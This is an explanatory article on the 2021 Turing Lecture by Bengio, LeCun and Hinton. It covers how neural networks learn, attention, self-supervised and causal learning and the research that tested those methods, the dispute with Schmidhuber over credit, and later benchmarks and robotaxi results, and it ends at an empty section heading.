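# "Deep Learning for AI": the 2021 Turing Lecture by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton

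## The article and its account of how neural networks learn

*Deep Learning for AI* is a review article on deep learning by the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton. In deep learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, many layers of simple computing units learn a task from examples. The article appeared online on 21 June 2021 and in print that July, on pages 58 to 65 of *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). It was their Turing Lecture, the address that goes with the A.M. Turing Award (hereafter "the lecture", as distinct from talks the three gave under similar titles).

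In March 2019, ACM named Bengio, LeCun and Hinton the winners of the 2018 Turing Award, the leading international prize in computer science, for breakthroughs that had made deep neural networks "a critical component of computing" (ACM, 2019). Google funds the prize of $1 million (WRAL TechWire). The field had spent decades on the margins, and Hinton took the award as a sign that his colleagues now accepted "that this stuff isn't crazy" (University of Toronto, *A.M. Turing Award, the 'Nobel Prize of computing,' given to Hinton*).

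The print version of *Deep Learning for AI* lists the senior posts all three held by 2021. Bengio was a professor at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of Mila, the Quebec AI institute he had founded. LeCun divided his time between New York University and Facebook, where he was chief AI scientist. Hinton was an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, a vice president at Google and chief scientific adviser of the Vector Institute, a Toronto research centre.

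The lecture begins by contrasting two ways of building AI and briefly recounting the history of deep learning up to 2012. It then explains some later advances, chiefly attention and learning without labels. It ends by listing what deep learning still could not do and suggesting directions for research.

### Learning by adjusting connections

Each unit in a neural network takes in numbers from the layer below, multiplies each one by a connection strength (a weight), adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The outputs of a whole layer form a list of numbers, its activity vector. Training also needs an objective function, a single number L that measures how badly the network is doing on a batch of examples. An algorithm called backpropagation works from the last layer to the first, using the chain rule of calculus, and finds for every weight w how much L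 would change if w changed slightly. The training program then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers L:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. It repeats this with a fresh random batch, many thousands of times. The random batches are why researchers call the procedure stochastic gradient descent.

Bengio and colleagues find it "very surprising" that such a simple approach works so well, given enough data and computation. They attribute much of this success to depth. Features in one layer combine in many different ways to form more abstract features in the next, so a network can reuse what it has learned. As evidence that depth adds something beyond size, they note that deep networks often do better on new examples than shallow networks with the same number of parameters.

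### Symbols and vectors

Bengio, LeCun and Hinton care more about what the layers learn than about the learning rule. In the older approach to AI, which they call the logic-inspired paradigm, programmers write knowledge as symbolic expressions and supply rules of inference for manipulating them. A symbol in such a system has no internal structure, and its meaning comes entirely from its relations to other symbols. A program given the fact that a shop opens on Tuesday therefore cannot infer anything about Thursday until someone adds a rule or category that links the two days.

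In the brain-inspired paradigm, the network turns each symbol into a vector of neural activity, called a distributed representation, and training gives similar concepts similar vectors. In the lecture's example, if Tuesday and Thursday have nearly the same vector, they will have nearly the same effects on everything downstream. If a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, its responses to the two days differ by W(t₁ − t₂), which is small when the vectors t₁ and t₂ are close together, unless W happens to magnify that difference. Whatever the network learns about Tuesday therefore carries over to Thursday without anyone writing a rule. This can also cause errors, because a network that has seen few examples will apply facts that hold only on Tuesdays to Thursdays as well, and it needs further training to distinguish the two days.

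Bengio and colleagues trace the idea to a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams, who showed on toy data that a network could learn such vectors and use them to fill in missing symbols. They follow it through Bengio's work on real sentences around 2000 to BERT, a language model that Google researchers released in 2018. They also suggest that people reason primarily by quick analogy and that step-by-step logic came much later, though the success of vectors in machines is fairly weak evidence for this. Their contrast between the paradigms is deliberately simple ("put simply", they write), and at the end of the lecture they adopt several of the older programme's aims.

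### How deep networks became trainable

For years most researchers believed that networks with many layers were too hard to train. The first remedy in the lecture's historical account is layer-by-layer pre-training, from the mid-2000s. One layer learns to encode the input so that the input can be reconstructed from the code. A second layer then learns to do the same for the activities of the first, and so on up the stack. Labels are needed only at the end, when the network learns to predict them from the top layer. Backpropagation then fine-tunes the whole stack, starting from the sensible weights that pre-training produced.

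A simpler remedy followed around 2011. Earlier networks mostly used smooth S-shaped functions in their units. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise (max(0, x)), and deep networks with such units trained well without any pre-training. "Deep Learning for AI" calls this success "mysterious". The usual explanation is that the logistic S-curve has a slope of at most 0.25, and backpropagation multiplies these slopes together across layers. Ignoring the weights, the product across ten layers is at most about one millionth, which leaves the early layers with almost no training signal. An active ReLU has a slope of exactly 1, so it does not shrink the product. Bengio and colleagues point out that pre-training still helps networks generalize, because it lets them draw on large amounts of unlabelled data.

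Deep learning first proved practical in speech recognition. In 2009 two graduate students used graphics processors (GPUs) to show that a pre-trained deep network could slightly beat the best existing results on TIMIT, a standard speech test. By 2012 Google had a version working in voice search on Android phones. That same year a deep network built by Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, with his help, almost halved the error rate in the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into a thousand classes. The lecture mainly credits Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators, who had gathered more than a million labelled images, and Krizhevsky, who had made very efficient use of several GPUs. Computer vision researchers then quickly dropped their hand-engineered methods. Hinton later described this as "the way the dam broke" to a University of Edinburgh interviewer.

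### Attention, step by step

After training, an ordinary layer applies the same fixed weights to every input. Attention lets the network determine, for each input, which parts should influence which others. Bengio and colleagues regard this as a change in kind, from machines that only transform vectors to machines that choose what to operate on. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, stacks many layers of self-attention, in which the elements of a sequence attend to one another.

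Suppose the network is updating its vector for "it" in the sentence "The cat slept because it was tired". This example uses invented numbers and, to keep the arithmetic short, divides the influence on that vector between only "cat" and "slept".

1. The network multiplies each word's vector by learned matrices to get a query (what this word is looking for), a key (what it offers to be matched against) and a value (the content it passes on).
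2. It compares the query of "it" with each key by a scalar product: multiply the matching entries, then add. With the query (1, 1), the key (1, 1) for "cat" scores 2 and the key (1, −1) for "slept" scores 0.
3. It turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The standard function for this is the softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Here e² ≈ 7.39 and e⁰ = 1, so the weights are 7.39/8.39 ≈ 0.88 and 1/8.39 ≈ 0.12.
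4. It mixes the values in those proportions. If "cat" has the value (10, 0) and "slept" has (0, 10), the result is about (8.8, 1.2), mostly "cat".

A real transformer does this for every word at once, usually scales down the scores before the softmax, and runs several comparisons in parallel (the "heads"), so that one word can draw on different words for different reasons. Every step is smooth, so backpropagation can adjust the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values. The calculation doesn't depend on the order of the words, so attention also works for sets and graphs, but language models have to add information about position separately.

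### Why learn without labels

The transformers of 2021 worked well with language because of self-supervised learning as well as attention. In self-supervised learning, a network is trained to predict hidden or corrupted parts of its input, such as a missing word, so nobody has to label the data. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton begin their case for this method with how people learn. They argue that a person can learn to drive with a few hours of practice because he or she has already learned how the world behaves from years of observation.

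They support this by counting bits of information. A label that picks out one of N classes carries at most log₂(N) bits, a maximum it reaches only when the classes are equally common. For ImageNet's thousand classes, the limit is just under 10 bits. The 2012 training set had about 1.2 million labelled images, so its labels together carried at most about 12 million bits, or 1.5 megabytes. A single colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, at 8 bits for each of three colours, holds about 1.6 million bits, so eight uncompressed images hold more bits than all the labels combined. Rewards in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, also carry only a few bits each.

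Counting raw bits overstates how much there is to learn from images, since neighbouring pixels largely repeat one another and much of the rest is noise. But even if only one bit in a hundred were worth learning, the images would still hold some 1,500 times as much information as the labels. A more serious limitation is that the count shows how little information labels carry, but not whether a network will extract anything useful from the images. A label, however short, at least concerns the thing somebody wants to know. Only results can show whether learning from unlabelled data works. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton already had good results for text, but for video they called the central difficulty "essentially an unsolved problem".

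### Energy, and the trouble with video

Video is difficult to predict because it can continue in many ways. A ball on the edge of a table may fall left or right, and a network that must output a single prediction tends to average the two into a blur. Bengio and colleagues propose that the network instead score candidate continuations. Given a clip X and a possible continuation Y, it computes an energy E(X, Y), which should be low when the two fit together and higher when they do not. Several continuations can then all have low energy. A footnote links this to probability by noting that energies that add up for independent systems must correspond to negative log probabilities.

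Training has to push energy down for real pairs and up for false ones. Without the second half a network could succeed by giving everything the same low energy. With words the false ones pose no problem, because the vocabulary is a finite list. The softmax does the job here as well:

P(Y | X) = e^(−E(X, Y)) / Σ e^(−E(X, Y′))

where the sum runs over every word Y′ in the vocabulary. Raising the probability of the right word automatically lowers that of all the others, and a computer can easily add up fifty thousand terms.

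No such list exists for video. The number of possible images for a single 256-by-256 colour frame has more than 470,000 digits. The training program can try only a few negative examples, and most choices are useless because random static already gets high energy, and pushing it higher teaches the network nothing. The useful negatives are wrong continuations that the network rates as plausible, and these are hard to find. Generative adversarial networks, which Bengio's group introduced in 2014, train a second network, the generator, to produce them. The generator follows the gradient of the energy towards outputs that the first network rates as plausible, while the first network learns to rate those outputs as implausible. "Deep Learning for AI" describes such pairs as "somewhat tricky to optimize".

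Another approach trains a network to produce similar vectors for two distorted versions of one image and dissimilar vectors for different images, instead of predicting pixels. The squared distance between the vectors serves as the energy. Two methods from 2020, SwAV and BYOL, don't need the pairs of different images, known as negative examples. LeCun based his later work on world models on predicting abstract representations like these.

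### The dispute over credit

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who has worked on neural networks since the 1980s, objects that the lecture credits the wrong people. His *Scientific Integrity and the History of Deep Learning* (2022) announced the third version of a long critique of the lecture and of ACM's reasons for the award. Two Japanese researchers are prominent in the critique. Shun-ichi Amari proposed training many-layered networks by stochastic gradient descent in 1967. Kunihiko Fukushima introduced rectified linear units in 1969 and, in 1979, the basic design of the convolutional network, the type of network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012.

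The lecture's reference list supports the complaint about omission, since none of its 87 entries is by Amari or Fukushima. It includes three works by Schmidhuber: his 1987 diploma thesis, cited for learning to learn; his 1997 paper with Sepp Hochreiter on long short-term memory (a network with a form of working memory); and a 2018 paper on discovering objects. Bengio, LeCun or Hinton wrote or co-wrote 35 of the 87. Some self-citation is natural in a prize lecture, where laureates describe the work that won the prize.

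The omission matters most in the passage on rectified linear units, because Bengio, LeCun and Hinton give a history there. They say that neuroscientists had long hypothesized such units, cite a 2001 textbook, and then name uses in artificial networks from 2009 and 2010. Fukushima's paper predates those uses by forty years. They write only that LeCun and his collaborators had been developing convolutional networks "for many years", which is true but omits where the design came from. Amari's absence matters less, since the lecture doesn't discuss who first trained multilayer networks by gradient descent.

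Schmidhuber provides some of the best evidence of how much the earlier work achieved. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline* (2013), he notes that Fukushima trained his network with local, unsupervised rules, and that LeCun's group applied backpropagation to the design in 1989, a combination that became essential to later competition winners. In *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022), he reports that Amari's experiment used a five-layer network in which two layers could learn. The network learned internal representations about two decades before the 1986 paper, when computing cost billions of times more. Schmidhuber acknowledges in the same history that his position may "seem to imply a conflict of interest", and several of his priority claims do concern his own group, including unsupervised pre-training in 1991 and a convolutional network that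 won four image contests in 2011 and 2012, before the ImageNet result.

None of the three authors appears to have published a reply to the critique of the lecture. Hinton made a statement that often comes up in this connection more than a year before the lecture. He posted it on Reddit in April 2020, in answer to Schmidhuber's attack on a different award, the Honda Prize. "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation," he wrote, as Synced reported in *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020). He conceded that he and his co-authors had failed to cite earlier inventors, whose work they did not know at the time, but claimed credit for showing clearly that the method could learn interesting internal representations. Schmidhuber answered that none of this challenged his facts, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Geoff Hinton Agrees That He Didn't Invent Backpropagation*.

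LeCun told Analytics India Magazine that Schmidhuber thinks whoever has the germ of an idea deserves the credit for everything that comes after it, but "that's not how things work". Schmidhuber answers that publication dates settle questions of priority. They do settle who came first, but they can't settle how much credit belongs to the people who later made an idea work, who are the only people the lecture covers.

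## Generalizing beyond the training data, and the case for learning causes

Bengio, LeCun and Hinton write that in 2021 neural networks still needed far more examples than people do, and performed worse when conditions changed. They treat these weaknesses as one problem and suggest that networks might overcome it by learning what causes what.

### What counts as generalizing

A developer who wants a program to name the animals in photographs might shuffle 10,000 pictures, train the program on 9,000 and test it on the other 1,000. Because of the shuffle, the test pictures come from the same probability distribution as the training pictures, as the iid (independent and identically distributed) assumption requires. The program can pass this test by relying on anything that tends to accompany the right answer, including the background.

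Suppose the developer then tests the program on pictures that automatic cameras took at night in another country. If the program still does well despite this change in distribution, it shows out-of-distribution generalization. Systematic generalization is the narrower ability to correctly interpret new combinations of known concepts, even ones that were very unlikely in training. For example, someone who knows what cows and skateboards look like will recognise a cow on a skateboard at first sight.

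Sample complexity is the number of examples a learner needs to generalize well. If a program needs 500 labelled pictures before it can reliably name an okapi, and a child needs two, the child has the lower sample complexity for okapis.

### Why the iid assumption fails

"Deep Learning for AI" argues that the iid assumption is unrealistic outside the laboratory, because people and other agents keep changing the world and a continual learner keeps meeting new things. In practice, even the best systems do worse in the field than in the lab, whereas people adapt to such changes after very few examples. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton conclude that robustness to change is a special case of low sample complexity, or needing few examples to learn, because a fully robust learner needs none from the new distribution.

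This treats robustness and learning speed as a single scale, but they are separate aims that call for different methods. A self-driving car has to respond correctly the first time it encounters a flooded road, while a translation program can usually be trained on some sentences of a new language before anyone relies on it. The methods the lecture cites for learning causes include one aimed at immediate robustness and another aimed at fast adaptation.

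Both need an assumption about how the world changes, because what a learner knows won't help it with a completely unrelated distribution. *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2019) assumes that changes are sparse. An agent can usually alter only one or two things at a time, and the other mechanisms stay the same. A change imposed on one variable in this way is called an intervention.

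"Deep Learning for AI" uses the example of rain and umbrellas. A change of climate alters how often it rains, but people still open umbrellas when it rains. Opening umbrellas on a dry day doesn't make it rain. Records of past days generally don't reveal which causes the other, because they show only that rain and open umbrellas occur together. A learner that knows the causal direction can work out what either change would do, even if it has never seen such a change.

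### Looking for what stays the same

*Invariant Risk Minimization*, by Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), uses the example of a network trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training pictures stood in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the network learned to classify the landscape, and it fails on a cow on a beach. The paper proposes keeping data from different sources in separate "environments" instead of shuffling it all together, so that a training program can detect which links vary between them. If cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another, the link between grass and cows varies, while the link between a cow's shape and the label "cow" doesn't.

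The method learns a representation Φ of the input and a classifier w that works on top of it:

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to: w is the best possible classifier on Φ in every training environment e

where Rₑ is the average error in environment e. Without the condition this is ordinary training, which only adds up the errors. The condition rules out any representation for which different environments would favour different classifiers.

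A small example shows why this picks out causes. Let X₁ cause Y with noise of variance σ², and let Y cause X₂ with noise of variance 1. The most accurate linear prediction of Y from both variables gives X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). This weight is 0.91 in an environment where σ² is 10 and 0.95 in one where σ² is 20, so the prediction fails the condition. A prediction from X₁ alone has a weight of 1 in both environments, so it meets the condition. It is less accurate in these two training environments, but it stays the same if someone intervenes and sets X₂ to a million, whereas the prediction from both variables is then off by about 900,000.

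The exact problem is hard to solve because it contains one optimization inside another. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a penalty:

minimize Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇w Rₑ(w·Φ)‖² ] over Φ, with the gradient taken at w = 1

Here Φ produces the prediction itself and w is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. If rescaling the predictions slightly would reduce the error in some environment, the gradient for that environment is not zero and the penalty is positive. λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to accuracy.

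They tested the method by training a network to classify handwritten digits as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so even perfect classification by shape would score only 75%. They also coloured each digit red or green. The colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test.

| Method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
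|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

A classifier that used only colour would average 85% in training and score 10% in the test, so the ordinary network had learned mostly colour. Invariant risk minimization scored within about six points of a network trained on images without colour.

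### Which model adapts faster

Bengio, Deleu and colleagues use changes in the data in another way. Suppose A causes B and each can take 10 values. One model describes the pair as P(A) and P(B | A), which follows the causal direction, and the other as P(B) and P(A | B). A distribution over 10 values needs 9 numbers, since the tenth follows from the rest. A conditional table has 10 such rows, so it needs 90. Both models therefore have 99 numbers, and they fit the original data equally well.

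Suppose an intervention changes P(A) but leaves the mechanism P(B | A) unchanged. The correct model then has only 9 numbers to relearn. The reversed model has to relearn all 99, because P(B) changes and so does P(A | B), which by Bayes' rule equals P(B | A)P(A)/P(B). In 10,000 simulated runs, the correct model usually adapted faster. Its advantage was largest within the first 10 to 20 new examples and disappeared once both models had seen enough data.

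The speed of adaptation can then serve as a training signal. The learner holds a number γ, which the logistic function turns into a probability s(γ) that A causes B. After each change in the data it calculates

R = −log[ s(γ) · L(A→B) + (1 − s(γ)) · L(B→A) ]

where each L is the likelihood that a model assigned to the new examples while it was adapting. Gradient descent on γ shifts belief towards the direction that adapts faster. Nobody has to tell the learner what the intervention was, which matters because real data seldom come with that information.

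### What happened when researchers tested the methods

*An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020), which Bengio co-wrote with Le Priol and others, undermined the argument from counting. Le Priol and colleagues point out that the speed of stochastic gradient descent typically depends mainly on how far the parameters have to move, not on how many have to change. When the cause changes, the conclusion still holds, because with 10 values the squared distance is at least 10 times as large for the reversed model. When the effect changes, the conclusion can fail. Counting would still give the correct model a slight lead, with 90 numbers to change against 99, but Le Priol and colleagues found cases in which the reversed model consistently adapted faster, "falsifying the initial hypothesis". In one set of simulations, the correct model still adapted faster on a balanced mixture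 of both changes. In another, which removed a statistical asymmetry between cause and effect, its advantage was slight when the cause changed, and neither model had a steady lead when the effect changed.

Invariant risk minimization did slightly worse on average than ordinary training in two comparisons. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the method's four inventors, compared nine training methods on seven image collections, each time holding back one type of image for the test. They trained 45,900 networks in all. Ordinary training with a large network, careful tuning and randomly altered copies of the images averaged 67.0% accuracy, invariant risk minimization 66.0%, and the best method 67.2%. However they chose the settings, no method beat the average of ordinary training by more than one point. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile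 Risk Minimization* (2022) listed averages of 63.3% for ordinary training and 61.6% for invariant risk minimization on five of the same collections.

Even on coloured digits, the advantage depended on how the researchers chose settings such as λ. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz averaged over three colour environments, testing on each in turn. When they chose settings by accuracy on the training environments, invariant risk minimization scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. When they used data from the test environment, the scores were 70.2% and 58.5%. This is a serious weakness, because ignoring colour lowers training accuracy, so a developer who chooses settings by that accuracy will discard the ones that work. The comparison also has limits. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubt that anyone should expect a network trained on photographs to recognise cartoons, and they allow that other methods might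 improve with similar tuning.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, explain part of the disappointment mathematically. In their linear model, the method reliably ignores misleading features only if there are more training environments than misleading features. Data from five hospitals would not be enough if the scans had 200 such features, such as the make of scanner. Coloured digits have two environments and one misleading feature, which comes close to meeting the condition, though the task isn't linear.

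For non-linear networks, they prove the worse result that a network can match the ideal predictor on almost all the training data, incur almost no penalty, and still behave like an ordinarily trained network in a sufficiently different environment. If the misleading correlations are reversed there, its accuracy can fall to nearly zero. The proof shows only that such a network exists, so training may not find it, but a low penalty still doesn't guarantee robustness.

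All three critical papers had appeared by October 2020, eight months before the lecture, but its reference list includes none of them. The lecture cautiously states that recent work "suggests" that training for robustness to interventions can help networks discover causes. Even so, mentioning that the evidence was already mixed would have helped readers.

### A theorem in favour of causes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that robust systems need causal knowledge under certain conditions. The failure of particular methods therefore doesn't show that such systems can do without it. An agent's regret is the expected reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. If its regret stays low under a large enough set of interventions, its decisions encode an approximate causal model of its environment, which becomes exact as regret falls to zero.

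The proof finds the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent bets at even odds on whether a hidden switch is on. An experimenter forces the switch on with probability q and otherwise leaves it alone. If a perfect agent changes its bet from "off" to "on" when q passes 0.375, the switch must be on 20% of the time when left alone, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. Richens and Everitt repeat this with mixtures of interventions on all the variables to recover the probabilities and determine which variable causes which.

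The theorem makes strong assumptions:

- The agent has to cope with interventions on every relevant variable in the environment, including those it can't observe. A system that copes with only some of them may have only part of the causal model.
- The agent's decision must not affect the environment. This covers diagnosis from a scan but not driving, where other road users react. Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended.
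- The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves. The theorem also leaves out some finely balanced exceptions.
- The agent knows which change has occurred. This doesn't weaken the conclusion, since adapting to an unknown change is at least as hard.

Also, "contains a causal model" means only that someone could reconstruct the model from the agent's choices, and the network need not hold anything like a diagram of causes.

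The result supports the lecture's goal but not the two methods. Ordinary training on varied enough data might produce the causal model by itself, and it must do so if it produces full robustness in the theorem's sense. But no training method can learn causal structure that the data don't determine, a problem Richens and Everitt stress.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cover agents whose actions do change their surroundings. They consider goals made up of as many as n steps and an agent whose chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Its behaviour then reveals the probability P of each outcome of each action, with an error of at most

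√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a probability of 0.5, with δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.075. Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need no such model. The later theorem assumes a fully observed world with a finite number of states and fixed laws. Since the lecture's concern was that the world keeps changing, the theorem supports it less than the title might suggest.

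### Language models and new problems

Neither theorem shows whether today's networks are robust. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exactness at Inference* that fitted networks generally aren't. They argue that a system generalizes outside its training data only if it computes exactly the structure that generated the data. A network of rectified linear units computes a function made of straight pieces, and the last piece continues indefinitely in a straight line. If the network has learned to square numbers between −1 and 4 and continues at the curve's final slope, it will estimate the square of 10 as about 64 rather than 100.

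Rocha and colleagues demonstrate the geometry on small networks. For language models they rely on earlier papers, which found that models repeat reasoning steps from their training data and fail on longer combinations of steps. That is weaker evidence about current systems, especially reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps. A system can also meet their criterion by finding an exact program and running it, so a language model that writes "x times x" and runs the code will get the correct answer, 100.

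Some evidence suggests that networks learn more than surface patterns. Richens and Everitt cite a small language model that was trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions outside the training distribution. Results on causal questions posed in words are harder to interpret. By 2024, language models had reached the best scores on several causal reasoning tests, but researchers disagreed about whether the models were really reasoning about causes. A model can answer that smoking causes cancer because people have written it many times, even if it cannot infer a new cause from data.

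A test on unfamiliar problems avoids some of this difficulty. In ARC-AGI-3, players must discover the rules of game-like environments by acting in them. At the launch in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) reports that ARC Prize verified the 100% score. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

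These scores are strong evidence against the idea that networks can't handle unfamiliar rules. The 30-point difference between Astra's two results also suggests that the software around a model can hide much of its ability. It is less clear how much of the gain reflects better adaptation in general, because developers had eight months to prepare their models for games of this type, and such preparation would bring the test closer to the training distribution.

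### Driving as the hard case

Bengio, LeCun and Hinton use driving to illustrate human flexibility. People can drive in a city with unusual traffic rules, or imagine driving on the moon, by recombining skills they already have. The three researchers hope that networks with reusable modules will learn to do the same.

Waymo, the robotaxi company, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, 2026). But on 11 November 2026 California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and no cars collided. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year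 but continued its service on city streets.

The two findings are compatible. A crash rate per mile mostly reflects everyday situations, and 270 million miles can include very few closures of this sort. Road works, police cars and stationary traffic are all familiar, but the combination was probably unusual, so the incident looks like a failure of systematic generalization. It is only one incident, though, and Waymo's cars combine learned components with maps and engineered software, so the fault may not lie in a neural network. A proper comparison would also require data on how often human drivers enter closed roads. Even so, the crash record shows that a car can be much safer than human drivers on average before it can handle every odd situation that most of them would find easy.

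## Deliberate reasoning and the claim that scale is not enough

Bengio, LeCun and Hinton also thought that deep learning was weak at slow, careful thinking. They used the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms, system 1 and system 2. System 1 tasks, such as recognising an object or following an ordinary sentence, feel effortless. System 2 tasks, such as long division or planning a route around a closed bridge, require conscious attention and a deliberate sequence of steps. Practice can move a task from system 2 to system 1, as when a learner driver stops having to think about changing gear. They wrote that networks in 2021 did best at system 1 tasks and that deep learning for system 2 was "still in its infancy".

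### The forecast and its premises

The lecture's forecast about scaling has four parts:

1. Giving networks more parameters, data and computation will improve existing systems a lot. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, already wrote noticeably better text than GPT-2, with 1.5 billion.
2. Current deep learning has fundamental deficiencies. It needs too many examples or trials, copes badly with changes in distribution, and is weak at system 2 tasks.
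3. Scaling alone cannot overcome these deficiencies.
4. Researchers therefore need architectures and training methods with new inductive biases, which are assumptions built into a learner that make it prefer some solutions over others.

The examples support the claim that scaling helps, and comparison with people supports the claim that networks had these weaknesses in 2021. But Bengio and colleagues give no separate argument that the weaknesses would persist with further scaling, and no date or test by which to judge that claim. They present the need for new biases mostly by asking how to build them in, so this part is closer to a research programme than a prediction.

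In a joint interview that *Communications of the ACM* published in June 2019, the three emphasised different things. Hinton said that neural networks scale, meaning that they improve with more data and a faster computer, without anyone writing more code. LeCun agreed that deep learning would last, but he was frustrated when people asked whether scaling current methods would be enough, and said "We need new paradigms." Bengio expected many years of useful applications from existing techniques but thought the field was "far from human-level AI". Hinton did not claim that scale would be enough, and in 2021 he told ACM that he expected "radically new ideas", according to TechTalks' *The future of deep learning, according to its pioneers*.

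### Objects and short-term memory

One proposal was to represent objects with groups of neurons. An ordinary unit outputs a single number, which can indicate that a mouth is present but not where it is or how it is tilted. In Hinton's capsule networks, a group of neurons outputs a vector that contains all of this. If one capsule detects a mouth and another a nose, the network can calculate from each part where the whole face should be. If the two predictions agree, the network has found a face. They disagree if, for example, the mouth is above the nose. Bengio and colleagues expected networks that used such geometry to be much harder to fool with tiny, deliberate changes to an image.

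Capsules never came into wide use, but the more general idea of giving each object its own vector spread through attention, which already represents every element of its input this way.

Fast weights were meant to provide a short-term memory. In most networks the weights change slowly over many examples, while the activities change with every input. Fast weights are an extra set of connections that change within a single task and soon fade. In a simple version, the network stores a value v under a key k by updating a matrix A:

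A ← λA + v kᵀ

where λ is slightly below 1, so that old entries fade. Multiplying A by a query q then retrieves the values whose keys match q. Bengio and colleagues hoped this would allow true recursion. To work out 3 × (4 + 5), a network could store its state partway through the multiplication, use the same neurons for the addition, and then recover the stored state to finish.

If nothing fades (λ = 1), the memory returns Σ v(k·q), which is what attention computes without the softmax. Transformers therefore had much of this ability already. They also keep earlier keys and values separate instead of adding them into one matrix. This avoids mixing them together but takes more memory as the text gets longer.

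### Modules and inductive biases

In *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019) observe that most processes affect one another only occasionally. For example, two balls move independently until they collide. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step and carries a state forward, normally has connections that let every part of that state influence every other part. To keep six processes fully separate, training would have to set five sixths of those connections to exactly zero.

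Their network, which Bengio co-developed, instead has separate modules from the start. At each step, every module forms a query from its own state and compares it with the input and with a blank. The modules that attend least to the blank, perhaps four out of six, read the input and update their states, while the rest stay unchanged. The active modules then use attention to read from all the others.

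In one test, networks trained to repeat a string of characters after a pause of 50 steps, then had to do so after a pause of 200. The modular network's error stayed at 0.00, while a transformer's rose to 0.54 and a standard recurrent network's to at least 3.56. In another, networks learned to classify handwritten digits from images of 14 by 14 pixels and were then tested on images of 24 by 24. The best modular network, which had four active modules, scored 38.1%, and a transformer scored 22.9%. With five active modules, the modular network scored only 22.1%, so the gain depended on a setting that a developer would have to choose without seeing the larger images.

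Goyal and colleagues were not trying to beat highly tuned systems, and they expected others to find better architectures. *Fast and Slow Learning of Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2021) developed the design further, but the design did not become a standard part of large language models. Many of these models do activate only part of the network at a time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word), according to *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). This technique, called mixture of experts, is older than the modular network, and its experts do not carry their own states from step to step.

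*Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020) sets out a broader programme, which would add biases drawn from conscious thought to deep learning. Every learner needs some bias, because many functions fit the same training data. Convolution, for example, builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. Under the proposed biases, knowledge should consist of pieces that can be reused in many cases, like functions in a computer program. Each piece should involve only a few variables, and chains of causes should be short.

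Goyal and Bengio describe a bias as "training data in disguise", and accept that its advantage may shrink when the real dataset is very large. Developers later trained language models on very large datasets, including 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3. Goyal and Bengio left open how to combine their proposed biases in one system, and the leading language models succeeded without solving that problem in the way they proposed. Language may have supplied some of the structure that the biases were meant to provide. Goyal and Bengio define high-level variables as those that people can generally put into words, and a sentence usually relates only a few of them.

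Bengio and colleagues also suggested that system 1 could guide system 2, perhaps as in AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. AlphaGo could not examine every continuation of a game. One of its networks, the value network, estimated how likely a player was to win from a given position, and the program used these quick estimates to decide which continuations to explore further. This suggestion came closest to what followed, although the best-documented reasoning model uses neither a search tree nor a value network.

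### Writing down the steps

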